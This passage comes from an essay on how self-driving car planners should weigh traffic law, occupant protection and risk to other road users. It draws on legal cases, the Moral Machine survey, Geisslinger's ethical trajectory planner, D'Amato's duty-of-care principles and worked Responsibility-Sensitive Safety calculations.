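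Other courts may be more lenient. D'Amato and colleagues report that Prakken cites case law accepting that a driver may run a red light to take an injured person to hospital. But a car can't easily verify a passenger's claim to be ill. When the Law Commission of England and Wales consulted on automated vehicles, some respondents accepted speeding to avoid a collision, but Reed and colleagues found that they would not support it merely because an occupant asked. A safer design would have the car drive lawfully towards the hospital or a meeting point with an ambulance while remote staff call for help.

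### Deciding before the court does

A judge or jury considers a necessity defense months after the event, with evidence about what happened and what else the driver could have done. The car has to act in the moment, on a prediction that may be wrong. Its developers decide even earlier, when they write or train a policy for thousands of situations that nobody has seen yet.

The Florida conditions make this awkward, because one concerns what the defendant reasonably believed and another requires the harm to have been real. Suppose the car swerves over a solid line because its software mistakes a drifting plastic sheet for a child. The mistake may have been reasonable, but no child was in danger. A developer can reduce such errors by making the car wait until it is nearly certain, but by then it may be too late to swerve. The conditions don't set a probability of collision at which the car should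 swerve. A threshold of 30% would produce more needless swerves than one of 90%, but fewer injured pedestrians.

It is also unclear whose decision a court would examine. Jurors can sympathise with a person who had a second to react, but engineers have months to decide how a car should respond. D'Amato and colleagues think that courts should hold programming decisions to the same standard of reasonableness as human actors. Developers would still have to guess what a jury will find reasonable, with few precedents to guide them. Most traffic violations go unnoticed, few of the rest lead to a trial, and fewer still reach an appeals court, whose ruling then applies in only one state. Some of those rulings are strict. A Florida court, for example, held that stopping more than 12 inches from the kerb justified a traffic stop.

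Writing the exception into a statute helps only partly. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to drive on a footpath, but protects drivers who prove that they did so to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. Reed and colleagues point out that an automated car would have to decide for itself what counts as an emergency. The Law Commission found very little case law on what the exception covers. In its consultation, most respondents would let a car mount the kerb as a last resort to avoid a collision. About a third would let it mount the kerb to keep traffic moving, which does not seem to be an emergency.

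Developers can at least have the planner record the danger it predicted, the lawful paths it considered and why it rejected them, so that a court can compare its choice with the conditions of the defence. But the record can also damage the developer's case. Reed and colleagues expect injured people to demand access to the algorithms and settings behind a car's choice, so a developer should assume that a jury will see the threshold.

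### Strict compliance or human custom

Outside emergencies, D'Amato and colleagues want cars to follow explicit traffic rules strictly, partly for the sake of democratic control. If a city lowers a speed limit from 30 mph to 20, many human drivers will ignore the change, but a fleet that obeys the law will slow down as soon as its software has the new limit. This would give elected officials a more effective way to make roads safer. Developers who think a rule is pointless should raise it with regulators instead of having their cars ignore it.

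People who would let cars drive more like humans can reply that traffic law has never worked so literally. Reed and colleagues describe how police let small breaches go or give a warning, whereas an automated car records every one. Some respondents to the Law Commission argued against giving automated cars the same tolerance. They said tolerances exist because old speedometers were inaccurate and people's attention lapses, and neither reason applies to an automated car. They also feared that any tolerance would become the new limit.

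Both sides claim their approach makes cars more predictable. Reed and colleagues argue that if people expect an automated car to stop at every red light, a car that sometimes doesn't may be driving inconsiderately. On the other side, Gerdes and Thornton recall that Google's early cars had trouble at four-way stops, where they waited for human drivers who rolled through without stopping. Reed and colleagues also cite Goodall's finding, from a study of everyday driving, that automated cars were 4.8 times more likely than human-driven ones to be hit from behind. This is weaker evidence for breaking the law than it looks, because Goodall suspected that where and when the cars stopped at junctions contributed, and a developer can often make a car stop less surprisingly without making it break any rule.

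The case for following human custom is stronger when a car has to merge. A car that cannot exceed the limit by even 1 mph may brake hard on the slip road and surprise the driver behind. Some respondents to the Law Commission said that a driver who needs excess speed to complete a manoeuvre should not have started it, or should abandon it. That is good advice for overtaking but less useful on a slip road that is about to end. Other respondents would permit speeding for only 5 or 10 seconds, which would cover most merges without letting the car match fast traffic for a whole journey.

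For sustained speeding, the case for strict compliance is stronger. A car has 36% more kinetic energy at 35 mph than at 30, however fast the surrounding traffic is moving. Strict compliance is also legally safer, since a manufacturer can't defend a speeding car by pointing to other drivers, and California police can now send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. Even the *My Car Broke the Law* post, which favours matching human tolerances, proposes that lawmakers write those tolerances into law or give manufacturers some leniency, so developers would not be making exceptions on their own.

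The choice also affects how engineers build the planner. Gerdes and Thornton observe that people treat traffic laws as costs, weighing the time saved by speeding against the likelihood and price of a ticket. A planner that did the same would need a penalty for each offence, and if engineers set the penalty for speeding too low, the car will speed whenever it is late. Making the law a hard constraint avoids this, but engineers must then write out every legal exception, or the car will stay stuck behind the double-parked van.

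### How legal texts handle the exception

German law sets out a procedure for cases like the van. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, part of a law on autonomous driving that took effect in July 2021, requires the vehicle to comply with traffic rules on its own. If it could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition, which here would mean stopping behind the van. It then sends a proposed manoeuvre and data about the situation to a remote human supervisor, who decides whether to approve the manoeuvre.

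This procedure is too slow to protect the scooter rider. For such cases, the same section requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. When damage to different legal interests is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. This supports crossing a line to save the rider, although the section doesn't list which traffic rules the car may break.

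Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel safely and legally. It defines "legally" as with an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction, so an occasional breach doesn't automatically disqualify a vehicle. Ministers must set out the details in a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety in Great Britain. In June 2025 the government said that it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Until the principles are settled, engineers can't tell from the Act how much risk of an infraction is acceptable.

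The UN regulations adopted in June 2026 also combine a human benchmark with a requirement to follow traffic rules. Those rules and their exceptions differ from country to country. A safe swerve out of the lane is legal in Texas after *Hardin*, but a manufacturer would have to check the local lane rule everywhere else it operates.

China approved its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated cars in August 2026, to take effect on 1 July 2027. According to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026), the systems must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver and avoid unnecessary risks to passengers and other road users. The standard also requires a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but the trigger China Daily reports is a human driver's failure to take over when prompted, not a conflict between traffic rules.

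The scooter rider's case is fairly easy to judge against a human benchmark, since an attentive driver would swerve if the next lane was free. The benchmark is less helpful in fast traffic, where many attentive drivers speed. Reed and colleagues note that the law presumes that a careful and competent driver obeys the road rules as a minimum. On that reading, a developer can't use the benchmark to justify copying what most drivers do.

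## Where "protect the user" breaks down

Traffic law protects everyone on the road, while "protect the user" is a promise a carmaker or taxi company makes to its customers. The promise could mean keeping the people on board alive, keeping them comfortable, getting them to their destination or doing what they ask. These aims can conflict, for example when a passenger in a hurry asks for a speed that makes any crash more dangerous. Each aim also fails in a different situation, so engineers need to test them separately.

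### Comfort, arrival and requests

Chang and colleagues interpret a Tesla's move into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle as putting comfort ahead of safety. Their own default ranking puts rules that directly affect people's safety first, rules about keeping to the road layout second, and comfort and progress towards the destination last. A planner with this ranking would slow down and drive through the puddle instead of crossing into the oncoming lane.

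Comfort may not fully explain the swerve. Chang and colleagues measure comfort by how hard the car accelerates in any direction and how abruptly its acceleration changes. By that measure, a swerve makes the ride less comfortable unless the puddle would have jolted the car more. Deep water can hide a pothole or make the tyres lose grip, so the swerve may have made the occupants safer. Engineers could test this by repeating the scene in simulation with shallow water and a car approaching in the other lane. If the planner still crosses the line, it is taking a serious risk for almost no benefit.

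"Get them there" fails as a principle when the car ought to stop. If fog two kilometres from a passenger's home becomes too thick for the car's operational design domain, a car that puts arrival first keeps going, while one that puts safety first slows down and enters a minimal risk condition. Arrival sometimes deserves a high rank. Chang and colleagues suggest that an ambulance on duty might rank progress above the rules about road layout, and so drive against the flow of traffic for a short distance. A taxi with the same ranking could do this just because its passenger was late.

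"Do what they ask" fails when the request puts other people at risk. Suppose a car's menu offers a "hurry" profile that lets the car drive 10 mph above the speed limit. The passenger accepts the extra danger by selecting it, but a pedestrian crossing the road has no say. Chang and colleagues score speeding by the square of the excess speed, so by their measure this profile is four times as bad as one that exceeds the limit by 5 mph. A passenger who selects it in effect moves arrival above the speed limit in the car's ranking.

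Some profiles are harmless, such as one that brakes more gently on an empty road or leaves a larger gap. Engineers can test profiles by running them all through the same scenarios. The user's choice should change the comfort of the ride and perhaps the journey time, but it shouldn't make the car break a higher-ranked rule it would otherwise keep.

### The Mercedes statement

Keeping the occupants alive is the most defensible meaning of "protect the user", and for a few days in October 2016 it seemed to be Mercedes-Benz's policy. According to Motor Authority, *Car and Driver* reported on 7 October that the company's self-driving cars would always put their own occupants first. The magazine quoted Christoph von Hugo, Mercedes-Benz's manager of driver assistance and active safety, who had said "Save the one in the car" at the Paris Motor Show.

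Von Hugo reasoned that the car has more control over what happens to its occupants. *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016) quotes him as saying that if you sacrificed the car, you wouldn't know what happened afterwards to the people you had initially saved. Morris finds this broadly compelling because crashes are so chaotic, and adds that the policy would seemingly make the cars more attractive to buyers.

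The company soon disowned the statement. Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* reproduces the correction from Daimler, the parent company, which said the press had misquoted its position. Daimler said that no programmer or automated system has the right to judge what one person's life is worth against another's, and that German law forbids choosing one person over another. It also said it had never made a decision in favour of occupants. Mercedes told Jalopnik that the quotation omitted some of von Hugo's words, but the correction did not include them. Auto Express' *Mercedes autonomous cars will protect occupants before pedestrians* reported that the company's safety executives had told Auto Express the same thing they told *Car and Driver*. This is weak confirmation, because the article printed the same sentences from the same motor show.

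The correction rules out weighing lives, but it doesn't give engineers a way to choose a path when every available one endangers someone. Daimler's answer was to avoid such situations altogether, and von Hugo had said in the original interview that 99% of the engineering work went into preventing them. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle what the car should do when such a situation can't be avoided.

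Von Hugo's argument about control is also weaker than it first appears. Suppose a car can hit a wall, with a 10% chance of killing its passenger, or stay on course, with a 60% chance of killing a pedestrian. The 60% already allows for the chance that the pedestrian jumps clear. Uncertainty about people outside the car is a reason to estimate their chances carefully, not to give their lives less weight. The car's body, belts and airbags also protect its occupants, so they can often survive a collision that would kill a pedestrian.

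The main objection to putting occupants first is that it shifts risk from passengers, who choose the trip and benefit from it, to people outside the car, such as cyclists, who never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the trip. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) warns that manufacturers nevertheless have a commercial incentive to favour passengers. If they do, collisions between automated cars and trucks could decline faster than other accidents, including those that injure pedestrians and cyclists.

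### What buyers want

There is some evidence that buyers prefer cars that protect them. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of nearly 2,000 Americans in total. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians, and average approval of the sacrifice was only 23% when it would save one pedestrian.

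The answers changed when the researchers asked about buying. In the third survey, 259 participants imagined riding with another person, in some cases a family member, and rated from 1 to 100 how likely they would be to buy each of two kinds of car. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians, but 19 for one that minimised casualties. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among algorithms. One that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 when participants considered what they would buy.

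Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because people want everyone else to have self-sacrificing cars. A government could require such cars, but participants didn't favour that either. In the final survey, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it. If the technology prevents many ordinary crashes, a rule that discourages people from buying it could cause more deaths than it prevents. This is the best argument for putting occupants first, because it also counts the lives of people outside the car.

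The argument depends on whether people would act as they said. Bonnefon and colleagues paid participants 25 cents each to imagine a product that none of them could buy, in crashes whose outcome was certain. They cautioned that these attitudes might not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. The finding applies even less directly to robotaxis, because passengers don't choose the algorithm and may never learn what it is.

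Other experiments support the moral half of the result more clearly than the commercial half. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), participants drove in virtual reality and could save a group of people by driving off a cliff. About half consistently sacrificed themselves to save even one person, and a model fitted to the data suggested that people would consistently sacrifice themselves to save five or more. The participants were in no real danger, so their choices may show only what they think they ought to do. Participants in *Humans, machines, and double standards?* also preferred actions that saved the most lives, but they always judged a human driver's action more justified than an automated car's. A manufacturer may therefore face more blame than a human driver would for the same decision.

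### The Moral Machine and its critics

The largest study of such dilemmas is an online game called the Moral Machine, launched in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Players saw a car certain to kill one of two groups and clicked the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors: species, number of people, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve.

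Because many factors varied at once, the researchers estimated each one's effect by averaging over the others. The effect of age was 0.49, meaning that the chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters in the game than for old ones. The difference would be roughly this size if players spared the younger group in about three-quarters of the dilemmas and the older group in a quarter. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and young people over old.

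Players had a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and it was about equally strong in all three broad groups of countries that the researchers identified. The study therefore does not support an occupant-first rule, although the players were judging as onlookers and not as people about to get into the car.

The preference for sparing the young conflicts with rules that a German government ethics commission proposed in 2017. As Awad and colleagues summarise them, the rules put human life above animal life in a dilemma and prohibit any distinction between people based on personal features such as age. They leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. They also prohibit parties who generate the risks of mobility from sacrificing uninvolved people. This last rule would prevent a car from swerving onto a pavement and killing a bystander to save its passengers.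 It gives less guidance when a car must choose between its passengers and another driver, because both are presumably generating risk.

Awad and colleagues do not argue that policymakers should follow the vote. They point out that the players chose to take part and may not represent their countries, and that real cars will never know the victims or outcomes with certainty. But they warn of a strong backlash when a car that gives children no special status kills a child.

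Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, doubt that the game measured what people want. They argue that the apparent preference for unequal treatment comes from forcing players to choose between two groups. They asked separate questions about how companies should program cars, and let participants answer that the car should treat both groups equally. That was the most common answer on every factor they tested except saving many people over few. The two results are compatible, since someone can favour a child when forced to choose and still not want a car to make the distinction. But a company drafting a policy can choose equal treatment, so Bigman and Gray's question is closer to the decision it faces.

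Even accurate votes would have to be combined somehow. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines a proposal that would infer each player's preferences, combine them into a single set of weights, and have the car choose the option that scores highest. The paper identifies fairness problems between groups with different preferences, and argues that these don't simply disappear when people within each group also disagree. Some popular preferences are also hard to defend. Noah Goodall, whose work on a car's duty to accept risk was discussed earlier, complained in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* that players put dogs ahead of criminals.

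D'Amato and colleagues' practical objection to minimising harm, that a car can't distinguish between people in fine detail, applies here too. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles*, a roundtable discussion by Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues (2021), the safety engineer Koopman asks what would happen if a car gave priority to hospital staff but recognised only those in scrubs. Other people might start wearing scrubs to get the same priority. The German rule avoids this problem, because a planner that may not use people's ages or jobs doesn't have to detect them.

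Kuipers, a computer scientist, adds that learner drivers already get better advice than can be drawn from these dilemmas. They learn to slow down in advance on a narrow street where something might suddenly block the way. This is a useful answer to "whom should the car save?", but slowing down and changing position also affect how much risk each person bears.

### A car between a truck and a cyclist

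Geisslinger's dissertation illustrates this with a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left lowers the cyclist's risk but raises that of the car's occupant, because a truck is much heavier than a car. The following invented numbers give each person's risk of injury per million passes, assuming the car has one occupant and the truck driver faces no risk.

| | Stay in position | Move 0.5 m towards the truck |
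|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 4 | 1 |
| Occupant's risk | 1 | 2 |
| Total risk | 5 | 3 |
| Highest risk to any one person | 4 | 2 |

An occupant-first planner stays in position because moving towards the truck would raise the occupant's risk of injury from 1 to 2 in a million per pass. Over a million passes, staying prevents one injury to an occupant but allows three more injuries to cyclists. A planner that minimises total risk would move towards the truck. So would one that gives priority to the worst-off person, because the highest risk anyone faces is 4 in a million if the car stays and 2 in a million if it moves.

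A maximum acceptable risk gives different results depending on the limit. If the limit is 3 per million for any one person, the car may move but may not stay. If it is 5, the car may do either, and the planner needs another principle to decide. If it is 1.5, both positions are unacceptable, so the car would have to slow down and drop back, or choose the lesser risk if it couldn't.

With more passengers, minimising total risk and prioritising the worst-off can lead to different choices. If the car carries four people and each faces the same risk as the single occupant did, the total risk is 8 if the car stays close to the cyclist and 9 if it moves away. Minimising total risk now means staying close, while prioritising the worst-off still means moving away. A designer who thinks a cyclist's safety shouldn't depend on how many people are in the passing car has a reason not to rely on total risk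 alone.

The example also counts a broken wrist and a fatal head injury as one injury each, so a planner that used these numbers could accept a rare death to avoid two minor injuries. To prevent this, the planner needs an estimate of how severe each collision would be.

### A planner that distributes risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a working motion planner that makes comparisons of this kind. At each step, the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one creates for every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other people will go.

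The harm estimate comes from a statistical model fitted to American crash data. It depends mainly on how sharply the collision changes a road user's velocity, which for road user A is

Δv = [mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B)] × relative speed.

If a 1.5-tonne car and a 15-tonne truck collide at a relative speed of 11 metres per second, the car's velocity changes by 10 metres per second and the truck's by only 1. The model treats people inside vehicles differently from pedestrians and cyclists, but it ignores age, sex and other personal characteristics, in keeping with the German rule.

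The planner combines five principles:

- *Overall risk.* The planner minimises the average risk across all road users. In the truck example, with one occupant and the cyclist, moving lowers the average from 2.5 to 1.5.
- *Equal treatment.* It minimises the differences between people's risks. Moving reduces the difference from 3 to 1. On its own, this principle would prefer a path on which both people faced a risk of 4, because the difference would be zero.
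- *Priority for the worst-off.* It minimises the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. This differs from the highest risk in the table. If the car could hit the cyclist at the same speed from either position, the greatest harm might be the same in both, and the principle would not help it choose.
- *Responsibility.* It gives less weight to the risk of someone who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.
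- *Maximum acceptable risk.* It rejects any path that exceeds a set limit, as long as a better class of path is available.

The last principle acts as a filter, and the other four form the planner's risk cost:

J(risk) = w₁ × overall risk + w₂ × inequality + w₃ × greatest harm − w₁ × responsibility discount.

Each w is a weight that designers can change. In normal driving, the planner adds costs for comfort and travel time to the risk cost and chooses the path with the lowest total. If no acceptable path is left, it drops comfort and travel time and minimises the risk cost alone. This puts comfort and travel time, two meanings of "protect the user", below safety.

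The responsibility discount is the most contentious part. Suppose the cyclist has broken a traffic rule, and the planner considers only overall risk and the discount. If it ignores three-quarters of the cyclist's risk, the total falls to 2 for staying and 2.25 for moving, so the car stays close to the cyclist. It does so whenever the discount exceeds two-thirds. Geisslinger and colleagues never allow a discount of 100%, and they hope the principle will discourage people from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. They also admit that the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. The principle would be hard to defend in the Dutch courts that Prakken studied, which expect drivers to anticipate other people's mistakes.

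Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimised only the risk to its own car, and with a standard planner that didn't account for risk. The selfish planner isolates "protect the user" as a principle.

The researchers concentrated on the 100 highest risks, because most of the others were close to zero under every planner. The selfish and ethical planners exposed their own cars to similar risks, but the ethical planner exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to significantly less risk. If this is right, ignoring everyone else did very little to protect the selfish planner's occupants. The results of the simulated crashes were less clear, with total harm to other road users similar under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly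 to inaccurate risk estimates and partly to the small number of accidents.

The test also left out several things that matter on a real road. Other road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the researchers switched off the responsibility principle, and the results don't show its effects. The other principles had equal weights, which the researchers chose only as an example. The risk estimates covered uncertainty about where others would go, but not the possibility that the car had failed to see them.

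*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that ethical driving is hard to define objectively, let alone measure. It presents the fairness of an existing planner, based on four ethical principles, as something that planner's developers argue. It proposes its own planner, which can switch between minimising risk from the car's perspective and from other road users' perspectives. Engineers could use this to check who gains and who loses from a manoeuvre, but they would still have to decide whose losses are acceptable.

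Geisslinger and colleagues wanted a social consensus to set the weights, and Geisslinger later ran an experiment to derive them from participants' preferences. This brings back some of the problems of the Moral Machine, since a majority may impose its chosen weights on a minority of road users. D'Amato and colleagues instead base the car's behavior in an unavoidable collision on the duty of care owed to each road user, which avoids setting weights by public vote.

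## One full set of principles, tested step by step

The duty of care is each road user's legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. D'Amato and colleagues make it the highest of four principles for a driverless car. Engineers can test their whole proposal because it is short, ranks its principles, and includes requirements for the motion planner. It gives no distances or speeds, so testers have to supply them.

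### The four principles

- *Principle 0, duty of care.* The car maintains a strict duty of care to each road user. It may not violate the duty it owes to one person in order to resolve a conflict with another.
- *Principle 1, active avoidance of harm.* The car sets aside a provision of the traffic code when four conditions hold. Doing so is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, the car has no way to avoid the collision within the rules, it predicts that following the code would cause greater harm, and the action does not breach the duty of care to anyone else.
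- *Principle 2A, explicit rules.* Where a traffic rule is explicit, the car complies with it unless principle 1 applies.
- *Principle 2B, ambiguous rules.* Where a rule needs interpretation, the car chooses manoeuvres that help it or other people keep moving, as long as they create no unreasonable risk.

Principle 0 limits principle 1, and principle 1 limits 2A. Principles 2A and 2B don't compete, because they cover different kinds of rule. For instance, where the local code lets drivers cross the centre line to pass an obstruction, principle 2B allows the car to treat the double-parked van as an obstruction.

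Principle 1 follows the necessity defence closely, except that D'Amato and colleagues reduce the defence's balance of harms to whether there is a collision. They do this because principle 0 already stops the car from passing harm on to someone else.

Principle 0 also gives their answer to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Suppose five people step out in front of a driverless car, which can avoid them only by mounting the pavement, where one person is standing. A planner that minimises total harm would steer the car onto the pavement. Under principle 0, the car brakes as hard as it can and stays on the road, because it owes a duty of care to the person on the pavement, who has no part in the conflict.

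In his interview with Stanford HAI, Gerdes says the car should resolve a conflict with whoever created it. People who follow the rules would then have nothing to fear from automated vehicles. He also expects that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would face significant liability. D'Amato and colleagues cite the philosopher Patrick Lin's warning that a car designed to minimise harm might aim for a cyclist wearing a helmet instead of one without, because the cyclist with the helmet is more likely to survive.

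### Three zones around the car

To make the principles usable in a planner, D'Amato and colleagues define three zones around the car, one inside another.

The largest is the *ride comfort zone*. As long as everyone else stays outside it, the car can respond to whatever they do without braking or steering uncomfortably hard. A manufacturer can choose the zone's size to suit the brand's driving style.

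The *duty-of-care zone* lies inside it. Its edge is the smallest distance to another road user or object that still satisfies the duty of care. That distance depends on how well the car can brake and steer in the current conditions, what behavior is reasonable to expect from other people, and the traffic code.

The *collision zone* is the car itself, plus a small buffer if the sensors can't locate objects precisely. When the planner predicts that someone will enter this zone, a collision is imminent and the car can consider breaking the code under principle 1. A breach of the duty-of-care zone alone does not allow this.

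D'Amato and colleagues call the person or thing that breaches a zone the "imminent hazard". The term doesn't imply fault. It covers a driver who runs a red light, and also a falling object, an animal, or someone the car itself has approached too closely.

### What the planner must do

The planner's requirements depend on which of four situations the car is in.

In *nominal conditions*, the planner keeps everyone outside the comfort zone, keeps the duty-of-care zone clear and follows the traffic code. If it can't do all three, it drops the comfort requirement.

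In an *imminent duty-of-care violation*, there is a hazard in the car's path but the planner doesn't predict a collision. For example, another driver cuts in six metres ahead. If the planner can't keep that driver out of the duty-of-care zone, it restores the gap within a reasonable time. Meanwhile, it must keep everyone else out of the zone and obey the code, so it can't cross a solid line to restore the gap.

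In an *imminent collision*, the planner works down a list and stops at the first kind of path it can find:

1. A path that avoids the collision, keeps everyone out of the duty-of-care zone and follows the code.
2. A path that avoids the collision and follows the code, but lets the hazard into the duty-of-care zone.
3. A path that avoids the collision by breaking the code, without bringing anyone else into the zone. The planner must also predict that the car will be back within the law, or safely stopped, by the end of the path.
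4. A path that uses all the available braking and steering to lessen the collision, keeps the zone clear of everyone else and ends in a safe state.

Step 3 includes the prediction because the planner looks only about ten seconds ahead. Without the prediction, the car might swerve to the wrong side of a long central barrier, on a path that looks safe for ten seconds and then leads into oncoming traffic.

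In a *faulted state*, a failure has limited the information available to the planner about the vehicle's surroundings. The planner follows the requirements that applied just before the failure as closely as it can.

### How large the duty-of-care zone should be

All of this depends on the size of the duty-of-care zone. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives one way to calculate it. The three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is also a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care.

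RSS derives the safe following distance from a worst case. The car in front brakes suddenly and hard. The car behind takes some time to respond, may be accelerating until it does, and then brakes less sharply than the car in front. The gap has to cover the difference between their stopping distances:

d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the rear car's response time, a is its maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking it will then apply, and B is the maximum braking assumed for the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

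Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open-source RSS library, suggests starting values of 1 second for t and 3.5, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B. With both cars travelling at 13.4 metres per second, or 30 mph, the formula gives

d = 13.40 + 1.75 + 35.70 − 11.22 = 39.6 metres.

This is a long gap for city traffic. Intel compares its results with the German custom of leaving a gap in metres equal to half the speed in kilometres per hour, which would be 24 metres here, and concludes that the values may need adjusting. Nearly all the difference comes from assuming that the rear car might be accelerating. If a is zero, the formula gives 24.6 metres.

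Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which keeps this longer following distance, and responds properly when it shrinks, will never hit the car in front. The proof holds only if the car in front brakes no harder than B. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 metres per second squared, 50% above the value it suggests for B. A developer could raise B to be safe, but at the extreme the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values.

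D'Amato and colleagues accept that the RSS distance satisfies the duty of care, but they consider it much larger than the law requires. They want a smaller zone because principle 0 forbids the car from bringing a bystander into it, even to save someone's life. A larger zone therefore leaves fewer ways to escape a collision.

The effect is greatest in the oncoming lane, where the RSS distance has to cover the stopping distances of both cars. With Intel's values, which include 2 seconds for a human driver to respond, two cars approaching each other at 13.4 metres per second need 154 metres between them. A planner that used this distance as its duty-of-care zone could rarely swerve across the centre line on a busy road. In ordinary driving, developers may still keep a larger margin than the duty of care requires, though D'Amato and colleagues worry that this would also remove options.

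### The pedestrian, with numbers

D'Amato and colleagues apply their principles to the pedestrian on the road with the double yellow line but give no numbers. Suppose the car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second when the pedestrian steps into the middle of its lane 15 metres ahead. The brakes take effect after 0.3 seconds and then slow the car at 7 metres per second squared.

During the delay the car travels 4.0 metres, which leaves 11.0. Braking over that distance reduces its speed to

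√(13.4² − 2 × 7 × 11.0) ≈ 5.1 metres per second.

So the car hits the pedestrian at about 11 mph. It needed just under 17 metres to stop.

Small changes in these numbers can determine whether the car stops in time. It would do so if the brakes took effect after 0.15 seconds. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of whether driving models react to hazards in their path, counts a collision as unavoidable only if constant braking of up to 8 metres per second squared could not prevent it. This collision is avoidable by that criterion, because a car that started braking at once would stop in 11.2 metres. The criterion also leaves out steering, which principle 1 requires the planner to consider. If the pedestrian had only just stepped off the kerb, the car might be able to pass them inside its own lane, and would then have no reason to break the code.

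With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, the first two steps of the list fail. At step 3, the planner evaluates crossing the double yellow line. If the car doesn't brake, it reaches the pedestrian 0.82 seconds after it begins to steer. Moving about 1.5 metres sideways in that time requires a sideways acceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared. Tyres that can brake at 7 metres per second squared can provide this, although a real car also needs a moment to turn its wheels.

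If the oncoming lane is empty and the car can return to its own lane, all the conditions of principle 1 hold and the car swerves. A harm-minimising planner would also swerve.

Now suppose an oncoming car is 60 metres away, also travelling at 13.4 metres per second. If the manoeuvre takes 3.5 seconds from the pedestrian's first step until the swerving car is back in its lane, the two cars would meet in the oncoming lane after 2.2 seconds. Principle 0 rules out the swerve, so the planner goes to step 4, brakes in its own lane and hits the pedestrian at 5.1 metres per second. A harm-minimising planner would again do the same, because a head-on crash at a combined speed of nearly 27 metres per second is far worse for everyone.

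RSS similarly requires a driver to avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another. But it also limits how quickly a car may accelerate sideways during an evasive manoeuvre, and Intel suggests a limit of 0.2 metres per second squared. At that rate the car would move 7 centimetres sideways before it reached the pedestrian, so it would hit them even if the other lane were empty. Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* notes that the library doesn't yet implement evasive manoeuvres. Developers who adopt RSS would have to choose a separate limit for emergencies.

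### A swerve that would hit nobody

The two planners disagree when the oncoming car is further away. At 120 metres, the driverless car could swerve round the pedestrian and return to its lane with about 26 metres to spare, roughly one second before the cars would have met. Nobody would be hurt, but the other driver would be frightened.

Under the principles, whether the car may swerve depends on the size of the duty-of-care zone. It may swerve if the zone extends 20 metres towards oncoming traffic, but must stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian if the zone extends 40 metres. D'Amato and colleagues warn against overly conservative zones, which partly addresses the problem, but as long as the zone is larger than the car, some swerves will breach it without hitting anyone.

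A developer could let the zone shrink when a collision is imminent. The "sudden emergency doctrine", which reduces the duty of care to others in an emergency, may give this some legal support. *SUBMISSION TO NTC*, a response to an Australian consultation on the safety of automated vehicles, reports that many jurisdictions recognise the doctrine. But a court might not extend it to a planner, since the planner's engineers had months to decide on the response.

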